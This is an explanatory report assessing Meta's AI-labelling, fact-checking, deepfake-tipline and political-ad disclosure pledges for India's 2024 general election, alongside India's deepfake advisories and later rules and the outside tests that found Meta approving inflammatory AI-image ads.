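# Meta's AI labeling and fact-checking pledges for India's 2024 general election

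## What Meta promised and what the Indian government asked for

India held a general election for the 543 elected seats of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June 2024. About 970 million people had registered to vote. In March, Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp, published a post on how it was preparing. Part of the post dealt with images, audio and video made with artificial intelligence (AI). That same month, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) advised online platforms to label such material.

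The worry was about deepfakes, realistic audio or video made or altered with AI that misleadingly shows a person saying or doing something. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that the tools had become cheap and needed little skill. Anyone could impersonate a candidate, an official or a news outlet, and the result could spread fast enough to undermine the vote or incite violence against religious minorities. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, called AI-generated audiovisual content a "threat to democracy". The parties were also using these tools. DGAP, a German foreign-policy think tank, cites an estimate that $50 million of roughly $16 billion in election spending went on AI-generated material, including digital recreations of dead party leaders. Labeling every AI-made item would therefore have covered much ordinary campaigning as well as fraud.

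What Meta can do about a deepfake depends on where it appears. Meta can label, demote or delete ordinary public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which the industry calls organic content. It reviews advertisements and keeps political ones for seven years in a public database called the Ad Library. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and recipients can read them. Meta cannot scan them for fakes, and a recipient has to send a suspicious clip out of the chat before anyone else can examine it. This was a serious limit in India, where, according to Human Rights Watch, the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had built a massive messaging operation on WhatsApp.

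### Meta's pledges

In its post, Meta (2024) described measures already in place as well as plans, and gave dates for only some of the plans. Six pledges are specific enough to check.

1. AI labels. Meta already put visible markers, invisible watermarks and metadata on photorealistic images from its own generator, Meta AI. That was a finished measure. For images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock, Meta said it was "building tools" and gave no date, which makes this part an undated intention.
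2. Ad disclosure. From 2024, advertisers worldwide had to declare certain uses of AI or digital editing in political and social-issue ads. The rule was already in force.
3. Fact-checking. Meta had 11 Indian partner organisations in March and added a twelfth, the news agency Press Trust of India, on 3 April, so it finished this expansion before voting began. It also promised to help partners find election posts through keyword detection "ahead of the elections period", a promise with a loose deadline. It was already giving them access to a search tool, the Meta Content Library.
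4. Tipline. Meta had joined the Misinformation Combat Alliance (MCA), a group of Indian fact-checking and media organisations, to introduce a WhatsApp number to which anyone could forward suspected deepfakes. The partnership existed, but Meta gave no launch date in the post and described the service's support for several languages in the future tense. The two also planned training for law enforcement officials.
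5. Public education. An eight-week safety campaign, "Know What's Real", had been running since the end of February, so it was due to finish in late April with most of the voting still to come. A second campaign, "Celebrate Each Vote", had a start date of late March. Meta planned it with online creators, mainly to raise turnout but also to debunk election falsehoods.
6. Operations centre. Meta promised an India-specific Elections Operations Center, where staff from its intelligence, engineering, policy, legal and other teams would look for threats in real time. The promise was tied to the approach of the election and had no calendar date. Meta did not say what, if anything, it would publish about the centre's work.

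Meta's labelling pledge was narrow. Meta labelled images from its own generator and was working on labelling those from six other companies, but it did not promise that Indian voters would see labels on AI content during the election. In its post, Meta made no promise to label AI-made video or voice clones (AI speech that imitates a particular person) outside advertising, although deepfakes are by definition audio or video. The ad rule covered video and audio but relied on advertisers' own disclosure, and Human Rights Watch objected that altered material could spread before anyone identified it.

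Fact-checking was the broader protection because it covered any fake, whether made with AI or crude editing. In Meta's third-party fact-checking programme, outside organisations rate posts and Meta reduces the reach of those they find false or altered. Meta says these partners examine a photo or clip, for instance with a reverse image search or by reading the metadata on when and where it was taken. They can rate it "Altered", a category for "faked, manipulated or transformed audio, video, or photos." Facebook then shows the post lower in feeds, and Meta says it "dramatically" cuts its distribution. Instagram drops it from Explore, the page of recommended posts, and features it less prominently in feeds and stories. Meta treats near-identical copies the same way, so partners need not rate each one.

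A post loses reach only after a fact-checker has reviewed and rated it, and Meta did not say how much reach it loses. The rating does not remove the post. Meta reserved deletion for what it regarded as the most serious misinformation, such as falsehoods that could suppress voting or contribute to imminent violence. For this election, on the advice of local partners, Meta included false claims that someone of one religion had physically harmed or harassed people of another. Meta also barred ads containing claims that fact-checkers had debunked.

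None of these measures apply inside WhatsApp chats. There, Meta relied on the tipline and a limit on forwarding. Users could send an already forwarded message to only one group at a time, down from five. By Meta's own count, the same limit on "highly forwarded" messages in 2020 had cut their number by more than 70% worldwide. That figure includes both true and false messages.

Meta also cited two voluntary agreements. The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections was a list of commitments that technology companies launched in February 2024. Social media platforms and the Election Commission of India, which runs the country's elections, had drawn up the Voluntary Code of Ethics in 2019. The code brought political ads on platforms such as Facebook and Google under the campaign guidelines for parties and candidates and, according to Meta, gave the commission a high-priority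 channel for flagging unlawful content. Human Rights Watch argued that the accord had no enforcement mechanism, and that the code did not clearly define political advertising or provide for anyone to monitor whether platforms complied.

### The ministry's advisories

Indian law calls a company that stores or transmits other people's material an intermediary. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post, as long as they carry out the "due diligence" duties in the IT Rules, 2021. This protection is known as safe harbour. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) oversees the IT Rules. It can also issue advisories, which give companies written guidance but are not themselves binding rules.

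India's IT ministry issued an advisory on deepfakes on 26 December 2023. According to LatestLY's *Seek nod before launching AI models in India*, it told social media platforms to follow the existing rules, which were about acting on complaints. Platforms had to remove impersonations, including morphed images, within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected, and resolve complaints about other prohibited content within 72 hours, according to a government answer in the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

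The next advisory went much further. The newspaper Udayavani reported that it followed a controversy over how Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, had answered questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. In *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), dated 1 March, MeitY told platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any "under-testing / unreliable" AI model. Platforms were also to warn users that such models' output might be wrong, and to make sure their systems did not "threaten the integrity of the electoral process". They had 15 days to report what they had done.

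The same document introduced the request for labels. It covered intermediaries whose software or other computer resource "permits or facilitates" the synthetic creation or modification of text, audio or video that could be used as misinformation or a deepfake. It asked them to label the material or embed permanent metadata in it, so that others could tell which intermediary's resource it came from or trace the person behind it.

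Most of the anger was about the permission clause. Start-ups warned that it could kill their ventures and favour large firms that could handle the paperwork (Nachiappan, 2024, *India's Nimble AI Approach*). Nachiappan also faulted the ministry for not defining "platform" or "under-tested and unreliable" and for leaving the consequences of ignoring the advisory unclear. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India" (IPRMENTLAW, 2024). Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, then wrote on X that it was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, noted that the official text made no such exception.

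On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and the 15-day report but keeping the labelling request. Under the new wording, which Udayavani quotes, the request covers information that "may be used potentially as misinformation or deepfake", and the label should show that somebody made or modified it "using the computer resource of the intermediary". If a user later alters the material, the metadata should make it possible to identify that user or the computer that made the change.

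The advisory's wording applies most naturally to companies whose own tools make the fakes. On this reading, Meta had to mark images from Meta AI, which it was already doing, but had no clear duty to mark a voice clone that someone made elsewhere and uploaded to Facebook. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), read the advisory more broadly, as covering material that users upload as well as material they make with a platform's tools. The firm also noted that MeitY had not explained which forms of labelling were acceptable or how duties might differ between kinds of intermediary. Because the advisory allowed either a label or metadata, a company could comply with a marker that voters would not see.

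It was also unclear who the advisory covered. AZB & Partners described it as addressed to all intermediaries and platforms. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported that the ministry had sent it to eight recipients: Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, along with Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft/LinkedIn and ShareChat. The article listed Google because of Gemini and Microsoft because of OpenAI. According to Inc42's *IT Ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout*, the advisory did not go to Adobe, one of the six firms whose images Meta hoped to recognise, or to the Indian AI companies Sarvam AI and Krutrim.

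The labelling request was probably not legally binding, although Business Today wrote that platforms were "now mandated" to label AI content and Human Rights Watch wrote that the guidance "requires" it. The law firm AZB & Partners concluded that the advisory was not binding, because its provisions were recommendations and MeitY had not issued them under any applicable section of the Act. The firm added that Vaishnaw had confirmed this, but the statement it cites dates from 4 March and so concerned the earlier text. IAPP also wrote that advisories are not binding rules in India, but noted that the replacement still warned of prosecution. In the 1 March text, at least, MeitY attached that threat to breaches of the Act and the Rules. A platform that removed unlawful content on time but labelled nothing would therefore have been hard to punish.

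Meta does not mention the advisory in its election post, and its ad disclosure rule applied worldwide, so there is no good reason to treat the pledges as a response to MeitY.

The Election Commission issued directions on 6 May, after two of the seven phases of voting. They applied to political parties and put no new duty on Meta. Fake videos of Home Minister Amit Shah, the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi and the actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh had already led to takedowns and criminal complaints, The Arunachal Times reported. A BJP delegation led by Vaishnaw had asked the commission for urgent measures a week before the directions, according to BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal*. In *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), the commission told parties not to publish or circulate deepfakes, to remove any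 within three hours of learning of them, to warn the party member responsible, and to report unlawful content and fake accounts to the platforms. BOOM noted that parties could still use AI tools.

### From request to rule

Labelling became compulsory almost two years after the election. MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules on 22 October 2025 and took comments until 6 November, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed rules for AI generated content amid deepfake concerns* (2025). The draft's main duties fell on "significant social media intermediaries", platforms with more users than a threshold the government sets. They would have to ask users whether an upload was synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic content. The draft text (MeitY, 2025) made platforms responsible for ensuring that no synthetic material appeared without a declaration or label.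 Unlike the advisories, it also specified a penalty. A platform that let such material through in breach of the rules would count as having failed its due diligence.

The final rules kept that design. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), a list of corrections in the official gazette, confirm their number, G.S.R. 120(E), and their date, 10 February 2026. They took effect on 20 February, which left platforms ten days to comply, as Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) pointed out. The government portal Vikaspedia, in *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment*, sets out the duties of large platforms under the new Rule 4(1A). Before publishing an upload, a platform must:

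- obtain the user's declaration on whether the content is synthetic;
- use reasonable technical measures, which may be automated, to verify it;
- show a clear and prominent label if the declaration or the check confirms that it is.

Platforms must now check uploads whichever tool made them, which settles the question that the 2024 wording left open. The definition covers audio and visual material that looks real and that viewers would probably take for an actual person or event, but it leaves out text, which the advisories had included. The rules also shorten the deadlines for removal, giving platforms three hours to act on a court order or a reasoned government notice, down from 36, and two hours to act on a complaint about impersonation. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reported that the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada,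 restated the labelling and metadata duties in parliament that August.

MeitY has since tried to give its advisories the force they lacked in 2024. A further draft, released on 30 March 2026, contains a new Rule 3(4), which MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) describes as "mandating compliance" with the ministry's advisories, directions and guidelines as part of due diligence. Platforms had been able to contest an advisory or delay acting on it without any clearly defined legal consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). Under the draft, they would risk losing their safe harbour for not complying, though the ministry would have to put each direction in writing and name its legal basis. The rule was still a proposal on 22 August 2026, when an official said the ministry might bring it into force separately from the rest of the draft, according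 to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

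## What Meta and its partners delivered, by their own records

### Labels on AI-made posts

Meta began labelling images, video and audio made with other companies' AI tools in May 2024, when Indians were already voting. A post could get the label, then worded "Made with AI", in two main ways. Meta's software could detect provenance signals, which are metadata or invisible watermarks that an AI tool adds to its output, or the uploader could declare that AI had generated the post. Axios' *Meta to broaden labeling of AI-made content* (2024) listed advice from fact-checkers as a third possible trigger, but Meta's later account, *Labeling AI Content* (2025), mentions only the first two.

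This worked much better for honest users than for deceptive ones. Meta wrote that it detected "industry standard AI image indicators", so labels on video and audio probably depended on the uploader disclosing AI use. Someone passing off a cloned voice as a politician's has no reason to do that. Some image generators add no indicator, and a screenshot normally loses the original metadata, so AI images could also go unlabeled, and a missing label was no evidence that a post was real.

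The labels also did not cover cheapfakes, which are misleading media made with simple editing or false captions. Meta had adopted the labels after a case about a cheapfake, a clip that looped footage of US President Joe Biden and his granddaughter to suggest inappropriate behaviour. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip did not break the company's manipulated-media rule, because nobody had used AI to alter it. The board recommended labelling misleading altered media instead of removing it. But Meta applied the labels only when it detected signs of AI or users disclosed that they had used it, so the Biden clip would still have gone unlabelled.

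Meta announced on 5 April that labelling would start in May, so the first two phases of voting, on 19 and 26 April, took place without it. On 10 May, after the third phase, Meta clarified that the plan covered only organic content, not advertisements. Meta has given only the month of the launch, so the labels could have been in place for at most five of the seven phases.

Meta changed the label twice soon after the election. It had found that its system was flagging posts with only minor AI edits as "Made with AI", which surprised many creators, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. In July it changed the wording to "AI info", to cover both content made with AI and content only edited with it. Meta was also due to stop removing videos solely for breaking its manipulated-media rule that month. Monika Bickert, its vice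 president of content policy, had said in April that Meta would keep this material up so that it could add labels and context, Axios reported.

In September Meta moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI tools had only edited, so viewers would see it only if they opened the menu. This made the label less useful against deepfakes, because many of them are edits of genuine footage, with a new voice track or altered lips.

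Meta has published a count of labelled organic posts for 1 to 29 October 2024, four months after the election.

| Platform | Labelled pieces of content with label views | Label views | Label actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | over 360 million | over 380 billion | over 26 million |
| Instagram | over 330 million | over 1 trillion | over 60 million |
| Threads | over 730,000 | over 150 million | over 480,000 |

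A "view" means that the label appeared on someone's screen, and an "action" means that someone did something with it, such as clicking to learn more. On Facebook there was roughly one action for every 15,000 views. Neither the trillion views nor the low action rate shows how many people noticed the label, since it could appear on a screen without being noticed, and plenty of people may have read it without clicking.

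The count includes no figure for India and no breakdown by subject, so nobody can tell from it how many of these posts were political or deceptive. Meta also gave no estimate of how much AI content it had missed, so the 360 million pieces could be most of the AI-made material on Facebook or a small part of it. Meta warned that its method was "still evolving" and that the figures might leave out labels on some AI-edited content. Meta was labelling content on a very large scale by October, but how much of that labelling Indian voters saw in May is unknown.

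### Fact-checking

Meta kept its promise to expand its fact-checking network in India, though the expansion was small. Meta's *Expanding Our Third-Party Fact Checking Program in India* (2022) records that the network reached 11 Indian partners in July 2022, when Meta added NewsMeter, which works mainly in the southern states. The partners then covered 15 Indian languages. By April 2024 they covered 16, plus English, and the network had a net gain of one partner, the Press Trust of India. India already had more of Meta's fact-checking partners than any other country in 2022.

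Search tools may have mattered more than the extra partner. Indian fact-checkers were the first in Meta's worldwide network to get access to the Meta Content Library, though Meta was still adding them in March. In its April update, Meta did not say whether the promised keyword detection was working.

It is also unclear whether these partners could rate posts by politicians. Meta's general policy worldwide since 2019 was not to send politicians' own statements to fact-checkers. The company did not mention that policy, or any exception to it, in its Indian election post. If the policy applied, a misleading AI video on a candidate's own page would usually have gone unrated, at least until someone debunked the same clip elsewhere.

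Meta's election updates contain no figures on how many Indian posts its partners rated, how long they took or how much reach the posts then lost. Outsiders were still short of such data in 2025, when *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System*, a submission to the Oversight Board, relied on research about X because Meta offered "limited India-specific transparency data". The submission came from the Trusted Information Alliance, formerly the Misinformation Combat Alliance (MCA), Meta's partner on the tipline. There is little evidence on speed beyond anecdote. A journalist who used to work at the Indian news site The Quint recalled in Columbia Journalism Review that Facebook posts sharing certain rumours soon carried warnings that they were false.

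On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and replace them with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. A note appears only if enough contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. The same day, Meta told its Indian partners by email that there would be "no impact" on their 2025 contracts, Hindustan Times reported. The fact-checkers were sceptical because Meta could end a contract with one month's notice. Two weeks later, Meta confirmed that it would keep fact-checkers outside the United States "for now", according to Storyboard18's *Meta confirms it will continue using fact checkers outside the U.S* (2025).

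The programme continued in India with less money. The Wire's *Meta to Slash Fees of Fact-Checking Partners in India* relayed a report in The Hindu that Meta was cutting its Indian partners' fees by a third to a half for six months. One person who knew of the discussions expected layoffs at smaller organisations. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion, cites media reports that Meta had renewed fact-checking contracts outside the United States for 2026 at reduced funding. When the board asked whether the list of countries with fact-checking would stay the same, Meta replied that it was "subject to change periodically".

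Cuts of this size hurt fact-checkers because they depend heavily on Meta for income. Worldwide, Meta's programme supplied an average of 34.3% of their revenue in 2025, down from 45.5%, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers*, a survey of 141 organisations. The survey gives no separate average for India. The Irish organisation Logically Facts stopped publishing in 2025 after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) still counted about two dozen active fact-checking projects in India in June 2026.

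Community Notes would be a poor substitute for fact-checking in India, if X's version is any guide. By December 2025, X users had written more than 2.5 million notes worldwide, but the Trusted Information Alliance found that only 2,241, about 0.09%, were in Indian languages, and only 55 of those were rated "helpful". The alliance represents fact-checkers whose funding is at stake, but the gap is too large for that interest to explain. The Oversight Board advised Meta to delay Community Notes in countries whose mix of languages it could not handle. Meta's reply, *Community Notes PAO* (2025), updated in June 2026, describes expansion beyond the United States as still under consideration.

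### The WhatsApp tipline

The MCA opened its deepfake tipline on 25 March 2024. TVNews4U (2024) reported that the service took audio notes and videos and offered support in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. Meta had promised a March launch in those four languages (*MCA's WhatsApp Helpline*, 2024), so the launch met this part of the pledge on schedule. Meta added the number to its announcement on 18 April, the day before voting started.

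In February 2024, Meta was reportedly planning to stop paying news organisations that fact-check misinformation on WhatsApp. Storyboard18's *Meta to stop payments to news organisations that fact-check misinformation on WhatsApp* (2024) relayed reports that the cuts could affect these organisations' ability to check material unrelated to elections.

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) examines clips that people send to its tipline. Its head, Pamposh Raina, described the procedure after the election in *Year of elections* (Raina, 2024). A bot guides the sender through the submission and offers short videos on how to spot synthetic media. The DAU's staff then review the clip. If they suspect that any part of it involves AI, they run it through several detection tools, some from partners and some free. If at least three tools indicate manipulation, the unit sends the clip to outside forensic and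 detection experts. After hearing back, it writes a report on whether the clip is synthetic or authentic, publishes the report on its website and sends it to the person who submitted the clip.

The DAU checks whether AI made or altered a clip and leaves fact-checkers to judge whether the clip's claims are true. It works with 12 media organisations and adds their fact-checks to its replies.

The three-tool threshold presumably saves the experts' time and reduces false alarms, but a fake that only one or two tools detect may never reach an expert. Audio fakes seem most likely to be missed, since Raina acknowledged that the tools sometimes struggle with AI-generated speech, especially when there is background noise or music. The DAU has since added a dedicated audio detector to its workflow.

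The tipline did not cover images. Meta's provenance checks did, but only on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A voter who received a suspicious AI-made picture in a WhatsApp chat was therefore helped by neither measure, and would have had to find a tipline run by one of the individual fact-checkers. When someone asked about a video, the report went only to that person. Others in the same chat would see it if that person forwarded it, or if they followed the DAU's website or WhatsApp Channel.

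The tipline received very few submissions. On 31 May, the day before the last phase of voting, *How is WhatsApp's tipline helping combat deepfakes in India* (Singh, 2024) put the total at "hundreds of messages". Raina later wrote of "hundreds of unique audio and video files". WhatsApp has over 400 million users in India, so even 999 files would be about one for every 400,000 users. There may have been more senders than files, because Raina counted unique files and a clip forwarded by many people would count only once. But some senders may have been professionals, since the DAU also invited fact-checkers and newsrooms to use the tipline.

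So few submissions could mean that deepfakes were rare, that few people had heard of the tipline, or that the best fakes aroused no suspicion. The DAU's figures don't show which of these explanations apply. The DAU also reported that after it alerted ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generation tools, the company banned a series of users who had made synthetic voices to spread misinformation.

Older tiplines give a better idea of what the method can achieve. Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, studied tips to a consortium of six Indian fact-checking organisations during state elections that coincided with a deadly wave of COVID-19. After cleaning the data, they had 580 claims in English, Hindi and Telugu from 451 users, taken from text messages the fact-checkers handled between March and May 2021. They measured the time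 from each claim's first arrival to the publication of a fact-check.

Claims took an average of 2.92 days to answer. About 94% had an answer within four days, but some took weeks. A rumour that surfaced in the silence period, the 48 hours before polling ends when Indian law restricts campaigning, would typically get its answer after people had voted. The DAU may have been faster or slower. Raina gave no response times for it, and it handled audio and video, which can require outside experts.

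The fact-checkers also reached no verdict in about two-thirds of cases because the message was out of scope, inconclusive or not detailed enough to check. Some users asked for general information, such as the capital of India, and others sent reminders. Only 143 of the 580 claims were about the elections. Shahi and Hale found no user who had sent claims to more than one organisation, and inferred that each tipline had its own audience. If so, a new number like the DAU's might not attract the users of existing tiplines.

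Tiplines can give early warning of rumours in encrypted chats, which a platform cannot see for itself. Earlier research cited by Shahi and Hale found that much of the content people send to tiplines arrives there before it appears in large public WhatsApp groups. Tiplines cannot show how common a rumour is, because people choose whether to send messages in and nobody counts the ones they leave out. The 2021 sample was also small, covered only text and came from organisations that had opted in. Hale is director of research at Meedan, a non-profit that makes tipline software, although its researchers choose their own questions and methods.

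The Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) continued after the election that prompted it. It was still publishing assessment reports in December 2025, and in February 2026 the Trusted Information Alliance still listed the unit as one of its two initiatives and invited people to report suspected deepfakes.

### Reach and effect

The records of Meta and the DAU are good evidence that each measure existed and fairly good evidence of when it started, but they are almost no evidence of how it affected Indian voters. Judging that would require knowing how many Indian posts Meta labelled and its partners rated during the voting, and how many people had already seen those posts. Meta could probably have worked out much of this, since it counted a trillion label views in 29 days and could presumably sort them by country.

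## What tests and investigations of political ads found

The disclosure rule for political ads was Meta's firmest pledge about AI, because it was already in force and came with a penalty. It was also the easiest for outsiders to check. The Ad Library shows who paid for a political ad and whether it carries an AI notice, and anyone can submit an ad to see whether Meta accepts it.

### The disclosure rule

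Meta announced the rule in November 2023, and it took effect worldwide on 1 January 2024, Fortune (2023) reported. It applies to ads about social issues, elections or politics. Clegg (2023), in *How Meta Is Planning for Elections in 2024*, writing as Meta's president of global affairs, listed what advertisers must declare. The ad has to contain a photorealistic image or video, or realistic-sounding audio, that somebody created or altered digitally, with AI or otherwise, so that it:

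- shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do;
- shows a realistic-looking person who does not exist or a realistic-looking event that never happened;
- changes footage of a real event; or
- portrays an event that allegedly took place, without being a true recording of it.

Advertisers did not have to declare cropping, colour correction and similar edits unless the change mattered to the ad's claim, according to Adgully's *Meta asks advertisers to disclose*. The rule covered any digital method, so they did have to declare a realistic fake made with ordinary editing software. The same clip in an unpaid post would not have received an AI label.

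The advertiser makes the declaration while buying the ad. Meta then adds a notice to the ad and to its entry in the Ad Library. The Wire, citing what Meta had told Al Jazeera, reported that the notice reads "Digitally created" and appears near the "Paid for by" line. If Meta finds that an advertiser failed to make a required disclosure, it rejects the ad, and it may impose further penalties for repeated failures.

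Meta had little automated help in finding undisclosed fakes. In 2024, its detection of images made with other companies' AI tools covered only organic posts. That year it also began labeling ad material made with its own AI tools (Pavón, 2025, *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products*). Meta began automatically detecting other companies' AI in ads only on 1 June 2026, according to its *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*.

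Political advertisers in India must also get Meta's authorisation, which involves verifying their identity and location. Since February 2019 their ads have carried a "Paid for by" or "Published by" line, worded by the advertiser, according to *Increasing Ad Transparency Ahead of India's General Elections* (Thukral and Schiff, 2018). If Meta's reviewers or software recognise an ad as political and it lacks this line, Meta rejects it, or stops it if it is already running.

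An AI-made ad could therefore run without a notice if the advertiser concealed the use of AI in the process for political ads, or submitted the ad as an ordinary commercial one and so, presumably, was never asked about AI.

### The Ekō test

Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses, and India Civil Watch International (ICWI), a North American group that monitors human rights in India, tested Meta's ad review between 8 and 13 May 2024. According to Ekō's *Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated ads targeting voters*, researchers outside India set up Facebook accounts and submitted 22 ads in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada. They aimed the ads at districts entering the silence period.

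Some of the ads called for violence against Muslims, one demanded the execution of an opposition politician, and two combined false claims about voting machines with calls for an uprising. The researchers based the ads on hate speech and disinformation already circulating in India. Each ad included an image made with Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, such as one of a person burning a voting machine or a place of worship on fire.

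Meta approved 14 of the 22 ads within 24 hours. It rejected five for hate speech or incitement to violence, and three because they might be political ads, which the researchers' accounts were not authorised to run. None of the approved ads had an AI label. The researchers withdrew every ad before it ran.

Press reports differ slightly on the numbers. Arab News reported 14 approvals, three more after minor edits, and five rejections. This also totals 22, but Ekō listed three rejections for being possibly political instead of three late approvals. Ekō also reported that its researchers got rejected material approved after revising and resubmitting it. The two counts would agree if Meta first rejected those three ads as political and later accepted revised versions, but neither source identifies them. Fourteen approvals is the better-supported figure, though 17 is possible.

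In a written reply that Ekō published with its findings, Meta asked for details of any content that might break its rules and promised to investigate. It restated the disclosure rule and said that political advertisers had to go through authorisation and were responsible for obeying the law. Meta also told Storyboard18 that it reviews ads in several layers, before and after they go live, and that it could not comment on the claims because the researchers had immediately deleted the ads.

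The test is strong evidence that Meta's review of ads before publication was failing. The offending material was blatant, and Meta had banned such content long before anyone made it with AI. By approving two of the ads, Meta also appears to have broken a promise in its March election post not to allow ads that question the legitimacy of an upcoming or ongoing election.

A disclosure rule for political ads can do little if Meta fails to recognise the ads as political, and Meta held back only three of the 22 ads as possibly political. Its category includes social issues as well as elections, so many more should have qualified. Most passed as ordinary ads, with no authorisation, named sponsor or declaration about AI.

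Ekō went too far in treating the missing labels as a broken promise. In *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (2024), Ekō campaigner Maen Hammad fairly criticized Meta's systems for being unable to detect "a handful of violent AI-generated images." But Meta had not promised to detect such images automatically in ads. It required advertisers to disclose them, and the advertisers in this test were researchers posing as people who would not. Even for ordinary posts, Meta's planned labels did not cover images from the maker of Stable Diffusion.

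Because the researchers withdrew the ads, the test also could not show whether Meta would have caught them later. They were right to do so, since running the ads would have exposed voters to incitement, but it meant that nobody could check Meta's defence. When Global Witness, a campaign group, tested YouTube's review of Indian election ads, Google similarly said that an ad that passes the first check can still be blocked later. Global Witness's *YouTube approves disinformation ads in India ahead of general election* objected that an ad can appear within hours of submission, and that the damage is done once it is live.

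Records of real ads suggest that Meta did review ads after approving them, but that this could be very slow. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News investigated a pro-BJP page called Sidha Chashma, in a report that The Wire republished. Meta approved the page's sponsor line in March 2024, then decided on 19 April, the first day of voting, that the line broke its rules, and took down the ads. By then the page had spent about ₹3.8 million, and its ads had appeared on screens at least 79 million times. The case was about sponsorship, not AI or hate speech, and Meta may act faster on incitement.

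The researchers wrote all 22 test ads themselves, so the 64% approval rate does not measure what share of real political ads were hateful or AI-made.

### Ads in the silence period

Ekō's researchers also found that Meta's system let them schedule the ads for the silence period. Ekō dated the test to the third and fourth phases of voting, while Scroll's *Meta approved ads inciting violence against Muslims during Lok Sabha polls* placed it between them. Scroll's timing fits the silence period before the fourth phase better than the one before the third.

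Meta did not promise to block political ads during the 48-hour silence period. It left compliance to advertisers and told Ekō that it took down potentially violating ads when the Election Commission flagged them. This left the commission to find each ad within the 48 hours. Real campaigns also advertised during a silence period. Ekō cites a study by Lokniti-CSDS, an Indian research programme on elections, which found that the BJP placed most of these ads and that Congress, the main opposition party, also ran many.

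Meta was stricter in the United States, where it blocked new political ads for the last week of the 2024 campaign. Clegg said this was because there may not be enough time in the final days to contest new claims, a reason that applies equally to India. A similar block in India would have been more complicated because the silence period fell on different dates in different constituencies, but Meta already lets advertisers target ads by place and date. According to Ekō, 38 Indian diaspora groups and their allies asked social media companies in April to stop all political ads during the 48-hour silence period.

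### A page that disclosed AI in hashtags

In April 2024, Al Jazeera published an investigation of real ads from Hokage Modi Sama, a page that promotes Prime Minister Modi. The page spent about ₹537,000 ($6,500) to boost 363 pieces of political content on Instagram in the 30 days to 29 March, The Wire reported from Al Jazeera's findings. About 50 of these, or 14%, were AI-generated images. The page marked them with hashtags such as #aiartwork and #midjourneyart, but they lacked the "Digitally created" notice. Meta told Al Jazeera that hashtags were not an acceptable form of disclosure.

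This is in some ways worse for Meta than the Ekō test. The ads were real, they ran, and the advertiser was open about using AI. Meta could have found many of them without image analysis by searching the captions for the word "midjourney". If Meta missed ads whose AI use was disclosed, it was unlikely to catch ads whose AI use was not.

It is less clear how many of the 50 images broke the rule. The rule covers only photorealistic images, and much of the AI art in Indian politics is plainly stylised. The Wire describes one of the boosted images as a realistic picture of Modi as Bhishma Pitamah, a figure from the Hindu epic Mahabharata. If it looked like a photograph, the rule's wording covers it, because it showed a real person doing something he had not done and the rule has no exception for scenes that nobody would take for real. A picture in the style of a painting or cartoon would fall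 outside the rule, even if AI made all of it.

Chowdhury (2024), in *Meta Platforms Littered With Political Deepfakes Under The Garb Of Satire*, judged that most deepfakes from parties and their surrogate pages were neither photorealistic nor realistic-sounding. Chowdhury mainly examined unpaid posts, but the same is probably true of many ads. The 50 images are therefore an upper limit on the page's violations that month. Because they come from one page, they can't be used to estimate the rate of violations among Indian political ads in general.

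Labelling the Modi picture would also have done little to prevent deception, since few voters would have mistaken it for news. But viewers could not tell from the page who was paying to promote the prime minister.

### Hidden sponsors

*Slander, Lies, and Incitement* identified 22 "shadow advertisers", pages that pay for political ads while hiding who funds them or which party they serve. One of them was Hokage Modi Sama. The London Story, an Indian diaspora group based in the Netherlands, produced the study with Ekō and ICWI. The researchers downloaded Ad Library data for the 90 days to 25 March 2024, took the 100 biggest buyers of political ads in India and picked out the shadow pages that supported the BJP and its leaders.

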